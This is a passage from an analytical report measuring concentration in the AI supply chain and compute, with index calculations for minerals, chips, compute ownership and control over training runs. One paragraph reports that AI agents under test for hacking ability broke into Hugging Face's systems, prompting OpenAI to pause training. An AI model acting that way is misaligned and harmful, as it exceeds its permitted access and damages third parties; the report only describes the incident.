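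Memory is also more concentrated when measured by country than by company. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and Micron is American. Combining the two Korean shares raises the index from 4,174 to 6,682 if Samsung has the 22% share, or to 6,568 if Micron does. The index for lithography is the same either way because there is only one company. Akimitsu's largest contrast is in model development, where the index is near 500 by company and above 5,000 by country.

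A count by country can assign production according to company headquarters or factory location. The government with legal authority over the exporter matters most for a trade restriction, while the factory's location matters most for an earthquake or a blockade. According to Akimitsu, 92% of the most advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan, which implies a concentration index of at least 8,464 by location. A TSMC factory in the United States would lower that index but leave TSMC's share as a company unchanged.

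Measuring concentration by country makes sense only if the government can make its companies act together. The United States and China have both shown that they can, at least for exports. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips through data centres in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China said the rules violated an understanding between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. Each country can withhold something the other needs, which a concentration index for one stage of the supply chain does not capture.

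Geology explains little of China's position. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves, but it mines 78% of the graphite and processes 93% of it. The concentration index by country rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. In every mineral for which Akimitsu could compare the two, reserves were less concentrated than production. Gallium has no deposits of its own, so producers recover it as a by-product of refining aluminium ore. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese material appeared. Akimitsu infers that other countries could rebuild the capacity, though that would take time. He also argues that antitrust law can do little about concentration in mining and processing, because an American merger review has no power over a foreign state's refineries.

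### Gallium and the loss of supply

Akimitsu's cost-share argument is that a cheap but essential input is dangerous because buyers might not be able to get it, not because its price might rise. Recent gallium prices support the part about cost. The world produced about 909 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, which would have cost about $1.7 billion at the record price of $1,850 a kilogram reported in April 2026. That is about a sixth of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at nearly $10 billion.

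China's controls on gallium are the best available test of the part about supply. In 2023 the government required exporters to obtain licences and to say who would use the metal. Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that the government approved most applications at first. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States, under a rule that officials would by default refuse licences for American buyers.

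The United States and China agreed on a trade truce in October 2025, and China suspended its ban on exporting critical minerals to the US for a year. The White House described the deal as the de facto removal of all the controls imposed since 2023. The Chinese notice was narrower and did not mention the licensing rules. In November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals to US* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, who points out that the general licensing requirements remain. A separate ban on exports to American military users or for military purposes also remains.

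Powers-Riggs and colleagues found that China's exports of unwrought gallium, the metal in its basic form, fell by 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by the spring of 2026, even though China had formally lifted its export ban. According to American customs data, gallium imports from China almost stopped after March 2025, apart from one shipment of about 3 kilograms in July. AXT, a company that makes gallium arsenide wafers, reported that China had not approved any permits for its American customers. Some gallium still reaches the United States because Chinese suppliers have mislabelled shipments and sent them through third countries.

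It is unclear why the licences are so slow. The ministry might have a backlog, worry about military uses, want to help Chinese chip companies, or want leverage in negotiations. Whatever the reason, gallium prices outside China more than tripled between the start of 2025 and April 2026, while prices inside China held steady, so manufacturers in China did not face the same shortage.

In September 2026, prices of gallium and germanium, another metal under the same controls, were 9 to 10 times their 2023 levels, according to Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. A source at an optics company said that many of its customers were willing to pay current prices for germanium, but the company could not get enough. Akimitsu describes the same situation for a different metal and industry.

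The evidence that these shortages affect AI hardware is weaker. Data centres use gallium nitride in power electronics, which convert and regulate electricity, so a shortage could delay a data centre even if the AI chips were available. But the shortages in these accounts mostly affect defence equipment, infrared optics and specialised semiconductors, and neither account describes an AI chip factory that had to stop production.

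Gallium's small share of the cost of AI hardware may even protect AI companies from a partial shortage. If gallium is a negligible part of a product's cost, the manufacturer can pay ten times the old price and outbid makers of cheaper goods. Those makers then have to find substitutes or do without, and some have already replaced gallium arsenide with indium phosphide. A partial cut would therefore affect AI hardware later than cheaper goods. Only a nearly complete embargo, or one that targeted AI companies and that smugglers could not evade, would have the effect Akimitsu fears. The 99% share makes such an embargo conceivable, but we cannot tell from it how well China could enforce one.

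### Why another study finds an index of 540

Cen and colleagues reach a very different figure. In their public dataset of links between organisations, compute and hardware has an HHI of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 540 on the usual 10,000-point scale, and an effective number of 18.4. By merger control standards, that would be an unconcentrated market, even though this part of the dataset includes Nvidia and TSMC.

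The two studies are compatible because they count different things. Cen and colleagues searched the web for news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships these documents described. For the concentration figures, they kept established relationships between companies and counted each combination of company pair, direction and relationship type once a month. A company's share is its fraction of all these relationships. An order for a million chips therefore counts as much as an order for a hundred, and deals that were never made public are left out.

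Buyers also count as participants, which keeps the index low. Suppose a monopoly supplied every chip to the other 739 organisations in the slice, with one documented relationship each. Each relationship counts once for the supplier and once for the buyer, so the supplier would have a 50% share and the buyers would split the other 50%. The index would be 50² plus about 3 points for the buyers, or 2,503, which is about the same as for four equal competitors in an ordinary market.

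The slice also combines chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and their customers in one reference total. Even with complete data, ASML's monopoly could not show up as a 100% share of that total, because ASML's relationships would be only a small part of it. Averaging the stages has the same problem.

Coverage is also uneven. The search started from 36 organisations that provide AI models and used English queries and a San Francisco location, so companies far from the model developers are more likely to be missing. The extraction seems fairly reliable. When the researchers checked 50 random relationships, they fully confirmed 45 and found one error, while the sources for the other four were no longer accessible. Cen and colleagues say that weighting by revenue would probably produce higher concentration.

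In this dataset, compute and hardware is still the most concentrated part of the industry, with an index of 540, compared with 360 for AI models and 260 for data. If all 740 compute and hardware organisations had the same number of relationships, the index would be about 14. Instead, the top tenth hold 85.5% of all relationships. The ranking broadly agrees with Akimitsu's view that hardware is more concentrated than models, although the levels are not comparable.

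The network data are more useful for tracing who depends on whom. To find possible bottlenecks, Cen and colleagues grouped the organisations into clusters and counted each organisation's ties to other clusters. In compute, Nvidia had 165 such ties and AMD had 48, while TSMC ranked eighth with 27. Most AI companies buy from Nvidia or a cloud provider and don't deal directly with TSMC. When the researchers instead used a ranking that accounts for who supplies whom, TSMC was the most upstream company.

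## Who owns and who uses AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of them come from its own TPU chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share has been falling.

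The shares stop at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI's data for early 2026 were not yet final when it calculated them. The shares are going out of date quickly. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone had about a tenth of the capacity of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it instead estimates the number of chips sold, mainly from chip makers' revenue and typical prices, and then allocates them to buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them. Nvidia's chips are harder to allocate. Nvidia has said that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each of them spends. Epoch AI adjusts the analysts'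 figures to fit Nvidia's statements and the buyers' own capital spending. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and 9% each to Amazon and Google.

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less than other cloud companies. If the hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, the average price is (1 − hd) times the full price, while they pay (1 − d) times the full price. A hyperscaler's dollar therefore buys

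(1 − hd)/(1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With half the market and a 10% discount, that is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

Epoch AI counts rented compute as belonging to the cloud company that provides it, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear among the owners. It also simplifies joint ownership. For example, it counts all of the Colossus 2 data centre as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it.

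The Chinese figure has a larger gap because it leaves out chips smuggled into the country despite American export controls. Epoch AI separately estimates these at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Counting them would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%, which would still exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Errors in the world total also affect measured concentration. An earlier edition of the estimate, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, gave the five hyperscalers about two thirds of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the organisation later found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from its "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Removing this excess would raise a share of 67.6% to 71%, so the correction probably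 explains the difference between the two editions. The correction alone would have raised an ownership index by about 10%.

### An index of ownership

At the end of 2025 the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the hyperscalers' 71% was about 14.2 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google's fleet at 4.98 million and Meta's at 2.31 million, which leaves 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. As an illustration that roughly follows their purchases, suppose Microsoft had 3.4 million, Amazon 2.4 million and Oracle 1.1 million. Two smaller owners also have estimates of their own. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, had about 852,000, and xAI had about 550,000. As percentages of 20 million, the seven shares give

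24.9² + 17² + 12² + 11.6² + 5.5² + 4.3² + 2.8² ≈ 1,240,

or an effective number of about 8.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumed split. If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had equal shares, the index would be about 1,180. It would still be below 1,600 even in the extreme case where Microsoft owned as much as Google, Oracle owned almost nothing, all the Chinese companies were a single owner, and the rest of the world's compute belonged to companies the size of CoreWeave. The ownership of AI compute is therefore not highly concentrated by the standards of American merger control.

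Ownership of AI compute is highly concentrated by country. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI are all American and together own about 78% of AI compute, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by owner's nationality is at least about 6,100. This index does not measure where the chips are located, since American companies also build data centres abroad.

Either ownership index says more about withholding power than about directing power, which the developers that rent the compute usually hold.

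### How much the leading developers use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five frontier developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned or rented it. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which has merged with SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
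| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28.4% | 8.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 25.8% | 7.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10.0% | 3.1% |

The evidence behind these figures is uneven. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's new hardware resembled what Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.743 million in the table. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's model uses 1,377 megawatts and about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which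 gives 1.19 million.

The estimate for Google DeepMind relies on more guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of Google's 4.98 million H100-equivalents were installed and running, or about 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that half still runs DeepMind's models for business customers, and some of the other half runs advertising and other products. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, so its overall share is

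0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%,

and 46% of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million. The 35% and the 57% are judgements with wide margins, which is why DeepMind's interval is so wide. Meta's estimate has the same weakness, because nobody outside the company knows how much of its compute goes to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

The estimate also treats cloud services differently between developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and the estimate counts the compute they use for this because Anthropic pays for it. It does not count the compute Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models, which could have added up to 25% to OpenAI's total. Leaving that compute out makes sense for measuring directing power, because OpenAI could not have moved it to research, but it means the two developers' totals are not quite comparable.

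### One set of developers, two very different indices

The five developers used about 6.13 million H100-equivalents between them. Squaring their shares of that total gives

HHI = 809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 = 2,219,

an effective number of 4.5. By the American guidelines this would be a highly concentrated market. With the world's 20 million H100-equivalents as the reference total, the same five developers contribute

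76 + 63 + 35 + 25 + 9 = 208.

Only the total used to calculate the developers' shares has changed. If a group has a fraction g of a larger total, each member's share of that total is g times its share of the group, so its squared share is g² times as large. Here g is 0.306, and 0.306² × 2,219 is 208.

The total for the five is better for judging whether one frontier developer is pulling away from the others. Five equal developers would score 2,000, so only 219 of the 2,219 points come from inequality, and no developer was far ahead in compute in December 2025. The world total is better for measuring how much of all AI compute the frontier developers have taken up and how much remains for a newcomer or a government to try to obtain. Most of the remainder is already in use, for example in recommendation systems, and much of it is committed under long contracts.

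The index of 208 is also incomplete, because it leaves out the users of the other 69% of the compute. If none of those users was larger than OpenAI, the complete index would be between 208 and about 810, which would still indicate an unconcentrated market.

The index depends much more on which total is used than on uncertainty about each developer's compute. Using shares of the world total instead of the five developers' combined total divides the index by more than ten. By comparison, the index for the five would rise from 2,219 to about 2,450 if DeepMind were at the top of its interval and the other four at their medians, and to about 2,790 if DeepMind and OpenAI were at the top of their intervals and the other three at the bottom.

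### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI compute at 10–15%, higher than the 8.7% found by dividing OpenAI's 1.743 million H100-equivalents by the world total of 20 million. Both percentages use the same figure for OpenAI, but the 20 million includes all the chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, some of which were still in transit or waiting for a data centre to be ready. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year, and OpenAI's share was 10.9%. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were running and its share was 14.5%.

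The operational total is the more consistent one to compare with figures for use, because chips that haven't been installed can't be used. The five developers contribute about 580 points when the reference is the operational total of 12 million, and about 325 when it is the larger total of 16 million. The larger total is still useful for looking ahead, since the chips awaiting installation already have owners and will soon be running.

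The two kinds of index can also diverge over time. Epoch AI gives what it calls a naive illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the two are equal in size, they contribute 200 points to the world index at the start and 3,200 at the end. An index for the two alone would stay at 5,000 and not show this change. The scenario is not a forecast, because growth on this scale would eventually require chip production to speed up a great deal.

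### Is the downstream end really unconcentrated?

Akimitsu argues that the public debate focuses on the wrong end of the supply chain. This view rests partly on three concentration indices for the downstream end, all below 1,800: 1,410 for cloud services, about 1,150 for model use and about 490 for model developers. These figures are plausible for what they measure, but none covers the capacity to train frontier models.

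The cloud index uses revenue from renting out computing infrastructure, 63% of which goes to the three largest companies. It is an imperfect proxy for installed AI hardware because it includes ordinary computing and storage alongside AI chips, and leaves out any compute that a company keeps for itself. It therefore omits Meta's 2.31 million H100-equivalents, since Meta has no cloud business, and the half of Google's AI compute that serves Google. The index for the ownership of AI chips is about 1,240, even lower than 1,410, so Akimitsu's conclusion holds for ownership by company, although his proxy ranks the owners differently.

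The index of model use covers only traffic on the routing platform OpenRouter, so it leaves out direct use of OpenAI's products by roughly one billion people. Popularity on the platform is also a poor guide to who owns hardware. Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for about 66% of the platform's activity in July 2026, while Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Any cloud company with enough chips can run these models, so their developers need no capacity of their own to reach those users.

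The figure of 490 for developers is based on how many models each organisation released. A company that released eight versions of a small model would count eight times as much as one that spent its whole budget on a single large model. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68. China leads by this count, even though American companies own at least fifteen times as much compute by Epoch AI's official figures, or six times as much if the highest smuggling estimate is right.

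The index for the five frontier developers is 2,219, which is above the 1,800 threshold, unlike Akimitsu's three figures. This does not refute him, because any index calculated for only five developers would be above 1,800. Adding competitors gives a fairer test. If a single Chinese developer used all the compute that Chinese companies officially own, about 1 million H100-equivalents, the index for the six would be about 1,840. One more developer of reasonable size would bring it below 1,800. Akimitsu's broader point that concentration is greater upstream holds in either case, since all these figures are far below the 8,100 for advanced packaging.

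Deciding whom to include in the total requires a standard for who could train a frontier model. A standard based on hardware alone is fairly easy to meet. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips to train frontier models, and by September 2025 Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training, mainly for self-driving cars. By chip count, Tesla had enough to match the previous year's frontier cluster, but it was not competing to build the most capable general models. The index would be lower if it counted everyone with that much hardware than if it counted only those who had recently trained a leading model.

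A better measure would also separate compute used for research and training from compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training in 2025. It infers from Alphabet's research spending that Google DeepMind may have used around 1 million, though it calls this evidence weak. OpenAI could therefore have had slightly less compute than Google DeepMind for building new models, despite its narrow lead in total compute.

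## Who controls a training run

A developer's compute shows how much training it could do, but other parties can also affect a training run. A cloud company can cut off access to the chips, an investor can refuse to pay for them, and a government can change what the developer may lawfully do. An index of control over training therefore depends on which party counts as the controller of each run.

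### The parties and their powers

Control over a run includes the ability to start it, stop it, set its training goals, decide who may use the resulting model, and copy the model's weights.

| Party | What it can do | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Start and stop runs, set training goals, release the model or keep it | Directing |
| Executives and board | Approve spending, overrule or dismiss the staff who carry out a run | Directing |
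| Cloud owner | Refuse, delay or end access to chips | Withholding |
| Investor | Refuse more money, and elect directors if its shares carry votes | Mostly withholding |
| Chip supplier | Refuse or delay new chips | Withholding |
| State | Block exports or customers, or compel a company by law | Both |

Starting a large run takes the cooperation of nearly everyone in the table, but a single refusal can be enough to stop it. The power to stop a run is therefore much more common than the power to direct one. A cloud owner can cut off the chips, and it also physically holds the machines that store the weights, so only its contract and the developer's security measures keep it from copying the weights.

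Developers' dependence on their cloud providers is an old concern. Belfield (2023), in *Compute and Antitrust*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had entered "compute partnerships" with Microsoft and Google, and warned that this could extend the big technology companies' dominance to new markets. But two disputes over control in 2026 centered on parties other than cloud providers. A developer stopped its own run in one, and in the other a government tried to change the terms on which a developer supplied its models.

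### OpenAI puts its largest planned run on hold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

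The run restarted on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first put new safety and security requirements in place, and it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

Neither statement mentions an order from a cloud owner, an investor, a supplier or a government. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release. On this evidence, the developer had the power to stop and restart the run. The others may also have had the power to stop it, but they did not have to use it.

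The statements are less clear about who inside OpenAI had this power. The company writes "we" throughout and does not name the person or committee that decided, but it is more specific about emergencies. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. So several teams can stop a run, at least temporarily, but far fewer people may have the power to restart it.

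OpenAI's reasons are also hard to check. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) reports that some commentators wondered whether laboratories might use safety pauses to explain away disappointing runs. The reason for the pause would not change who controlled the run.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using special versions of Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed.

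On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might make it supply its services without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

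The two threats involved different kinds of power. Using the Defense Production Act would have given the state directing power, because it would have decided who could use the model and for what. The commercial ban was an attempt at withholding, because it threatened the revenue that pays for training. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. Read literally, the ban also covered Anthropic's suppliers. It would have made Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and rent Anthropic much of its compute, choose between the two customers. The court found that the statute behind the designation gave Hegseth no authority to impose such a boycott.

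Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. That arrangement would have given Anthropic some directing power over the use of its models during operations. But the court found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model it had delivered, or see what the department typed into it. Its restrictions on use were contractual, and it could not enforce them technically. A developer without such access has most of its directing power before delivery, when it decides what the model learns.

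Two federal courts reached different results on the supply chain designations. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court noted that the department remained free to choose its own AI vendor. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the D.C. case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, manipulated Claude's design and operation when it trained restrictions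 into the model.

This reasoning matters for control over training because it lets the government penalise a supplier for what the supplier trains a model to refuse. Anthropic argues that the ruling extends a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, but as of 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Neither ruling ordered Anthropic to lift its restrictions. The government did the company a great deal of commercial damage but had not obtained the terms it wanted.

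### An index of training runs

An HHI for control over training can count each run in proportion to the compute it used. If T is the compute of all the runs in a year and T꜀ is the compute of the runs that party c controlled, then

run-level index = 10,000 × Σ (T꜀/T)²,

with the sum taken over all the controllers. For example, if one developer carried out a run of 6 units and another carried out two runs of 2 units each, their shares would be 60% and 40% and the index would be 5,200.

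Epoch AI's model database is the obvious source of data for this index. A rough calculation for 2023 can use its estimates for four large runs. In units of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, these are about 5.0 for Google's Gemini Ultra, 2.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 1.0 for the start-up Inflection's Inflection-2, and 0.7 for Google's PaLM 2. Google has 65% of their combined compute, OpenAI 24% and Inflection 11%, so the index is about 4,900. A complete figure for the year would also include many smaller runs and some of unknown size, since the database had training compute for only 44 of that year's 70 notable base models.

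The choice of date strongly affects the index even for these four. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that developers publish models some time after training them. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but had finished training it in August 2022. Counting that run in 2022 would raise the 2023 index from 4,900 to about 7,470, although nobody's control would have changed. Averaging over two or three years would make the index less sensitive to release dates.

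A minimum size for the runs causes a similar problem. The first model in the database with an estimate above 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. That day, an index limited to runs of that size would have been 10,000, the maximum. Other developers were also training large models, so the score would have reflected the cut-off more than xAI's control of the field. A relative threshold partly avoids this problem. Epoch AI counts the models in each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and the historical median is only three. An index for so few runs would still change a lot when one developer skipped a year.

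The index also depends on what counts as a separate run. Epoch AI does not count additional training on an existing model. For example, it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This convention keeps many small variants out of the count, but it would also leave out the reinforcement-learning run that OpenAI put on hold in August 2026. That run was large enough to be a major decision for the company, so a run-level index should include it and weight it by the additional compute it used.

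For more recent years, compute use can serve as a proxy for training compute. If the five frontier developers had all devoted the same fraction of their compute to training runs in December 2025, the run-level index would equal their index for compute use, 2,219. But if OpenAI had devoted 10% and the other four 5%, the run-level index would be about 2,820. The true fractions are unknown and may be small. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and found the same pattern at other laboratories.

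### Cloud owners and states as controllers

Assigning the same runs to the companies that own the chips can raise or lower the index. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, but there is no precise breakdown of their training by provider, so the table uses hypothetical splits. In every row, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use their own companies' chips, and each developer's share of training equals its share of the five developers' combined compute.

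| Controller of each run | Index |
|---|---|
| The developer | 2,219 |
| The cloud owner, if OpenAI rents only from Microsoft and Anthropic only from Amazon | 2,219 |
| The cloud owner, if OpenAI rents only from Microsoft, and Anthropic equally from Amazon and Google | 2,530 |
| The cloud owner, if OpenAI rents only from Microsoft and Anthropic only from Google | 3,220 |
| The cloud owner, if OpenAI rents equally from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic only from Amazon | 1,680 |
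| The state | 10,000 |

In the second row, Microsoft replaces OpenAI and Amazon replaces Anthropic as controllers. Each has the same share as the company it replaces, so the index doesn't change. Because the index can stay the same even when control changes completely, anyone who publishes a figure should name the controllers.

The table also splits runs more gradually than would happen in practice. A developer may spread its compute over several cloud companies but carry out its largest run at one site. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for its largest run so far, at a site in Stargate, its joint data centre programme. An index by cloud owner would have to assign that whole run to one company, and it would need a rule for sites where one company owns the building and another owns the chips.

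The index by state is 10,000 because all five developers belong to American companies. Adding a Chinese developer that used all the compute Chinese companies officially owned would lower it to about 7,590. These figures are useful for judging which governments could intervene in training, but they greatly exaggerate how far the US government directs it. OpenAI stopped and restarted its own run, and Anthropic held out against the Department of War.

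A government isn't a single actor either. On 4 March 2026, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, the department's negotiator told the company "we are very close here" on a contract. Within weeks, according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. That summer, a federal judge overturned the designation. Counting the government as the sole controller of American training hides the checks that someone worried about unchecked power would most want to measure.

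### Part-ownership

The ordinary HHI treats two developers as fully independent even if the same investor owns part of both. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed the standard correction in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). Let βᵢⱼ be investor i's share of developer j's profits, and γᵢⱼ the weight of investor i in j's decisions. O'Brien and Salop assume that managers try to maximise their investors' returns from all their holdings, and give more weight to investors with more control. The managers of developer j then value a dollar of profit at developer k as much as

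wⱼₖ = (Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ) / (Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ)

dollars of their own company's profit. The modified HHI is

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖsⱼsₖ.

When j and k are the same developer, w is 1, so those terms add up to the ordinary HHI. The remaining terms raise the index for each pair of developers with a shared investor. The formula comes from the same Cournot model that links the ordinary index to prices. A company that gives weight to a rival's profits considers some of the harm its extra sales do to that rival, so its margin rises from sⱼ/ε to (sⱼ + Σwⱼₖsₖ)/ε, summed over its rivals. The average margin across the market is then MHHI/10,000, divided by ε.

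Suppose developer A carries out 60% of all training and developer B 40%, so the ordinary index is 5,200. One investor owns 20% of each developer. The effect of those stakes depends on who owns the remaining shares and who holds the voting rights.

| Other owners and votes | w | MHHI |
|---|---|---|
| The shared investor has no votes | 0 | 5,200 |
| Each developer has a founder with the other 80%, and votes follow shares | 0.06 | 5,480 |
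| Each developer has 80 other owners with 1% each, and votes follow shares | 0.83 | 9,200 |
| The shared investor has all the votes | 1 | 10,000 |

In the second row, w is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06, and the addition is 2 × 60 × 40 × 0.06, or about 280 points. If the other 80% of A is instead split among 80 owners with 1% each, the denominator falls to 0.2² + 80 × 0.01² = 0.048, so w rises to 0.83. These small owners have no interest in B's profits, but the formula gives them little weight because each has so few votes. It is doubtful that managers neglect small shareholders to this extent. The modified index can be anywhere from 5,200 to 10,000 for the same 20% stake, so the assumption about control matters much more than the size of the stake.

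O'Brien and Salop were also concerned with prices. An investor that profits from two developers might prefer them to compete less, but sharing in their profits doesn't give it a say in what either one trains. The control weights γ matter far more than the profit shares β for the power to direct training.

### Stakes and contracts that are hard to code

The ties between Microsoft and OpenAI show how far β and γ can diverge. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26%. Their profit shares were almost equal, but the Foundation had all the control as measured by the right to appoint the corporation's directors.

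The same agreement changed Microsoft's role as OpenAI's compute supplier. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with compute, which gave OpenAI more freedom to rent elsewhere. Coding the deal only as a stronger or weaker tie would miss one of these changes.

According to court filings that the New York Times reported in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes and no board seat. Google therefore had no say in Anthropic's decisions, and Anthropic had no reason to consider Google's profits. But Google received part of Anthropic's profits, so it had a reason to compete a little less hard. In the formula, w is 0.14 for the weight Google gives to Anthropic's profits and zero for the weight Anthropic gives to Google's. At the two developers' December 2025 shares of compute,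 the stake would add 25.8 × 19.4 × 0.14, or about 70 points, to the index of 2,219.

Amazon's tie to Anthropic would add nothing to the modified index, which covers only ties among the five frontier developers, because Amazon is not one of them. By late 2024 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which named it as its main cloud and training partner. An index meant to capture part-ownership would therefore omit one of Anthropic's most important investors and major compute suppliers. Later investments have changed the ownership of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so these percentages describe ownership at the time of the announcements and filings, not at the end of 2026.

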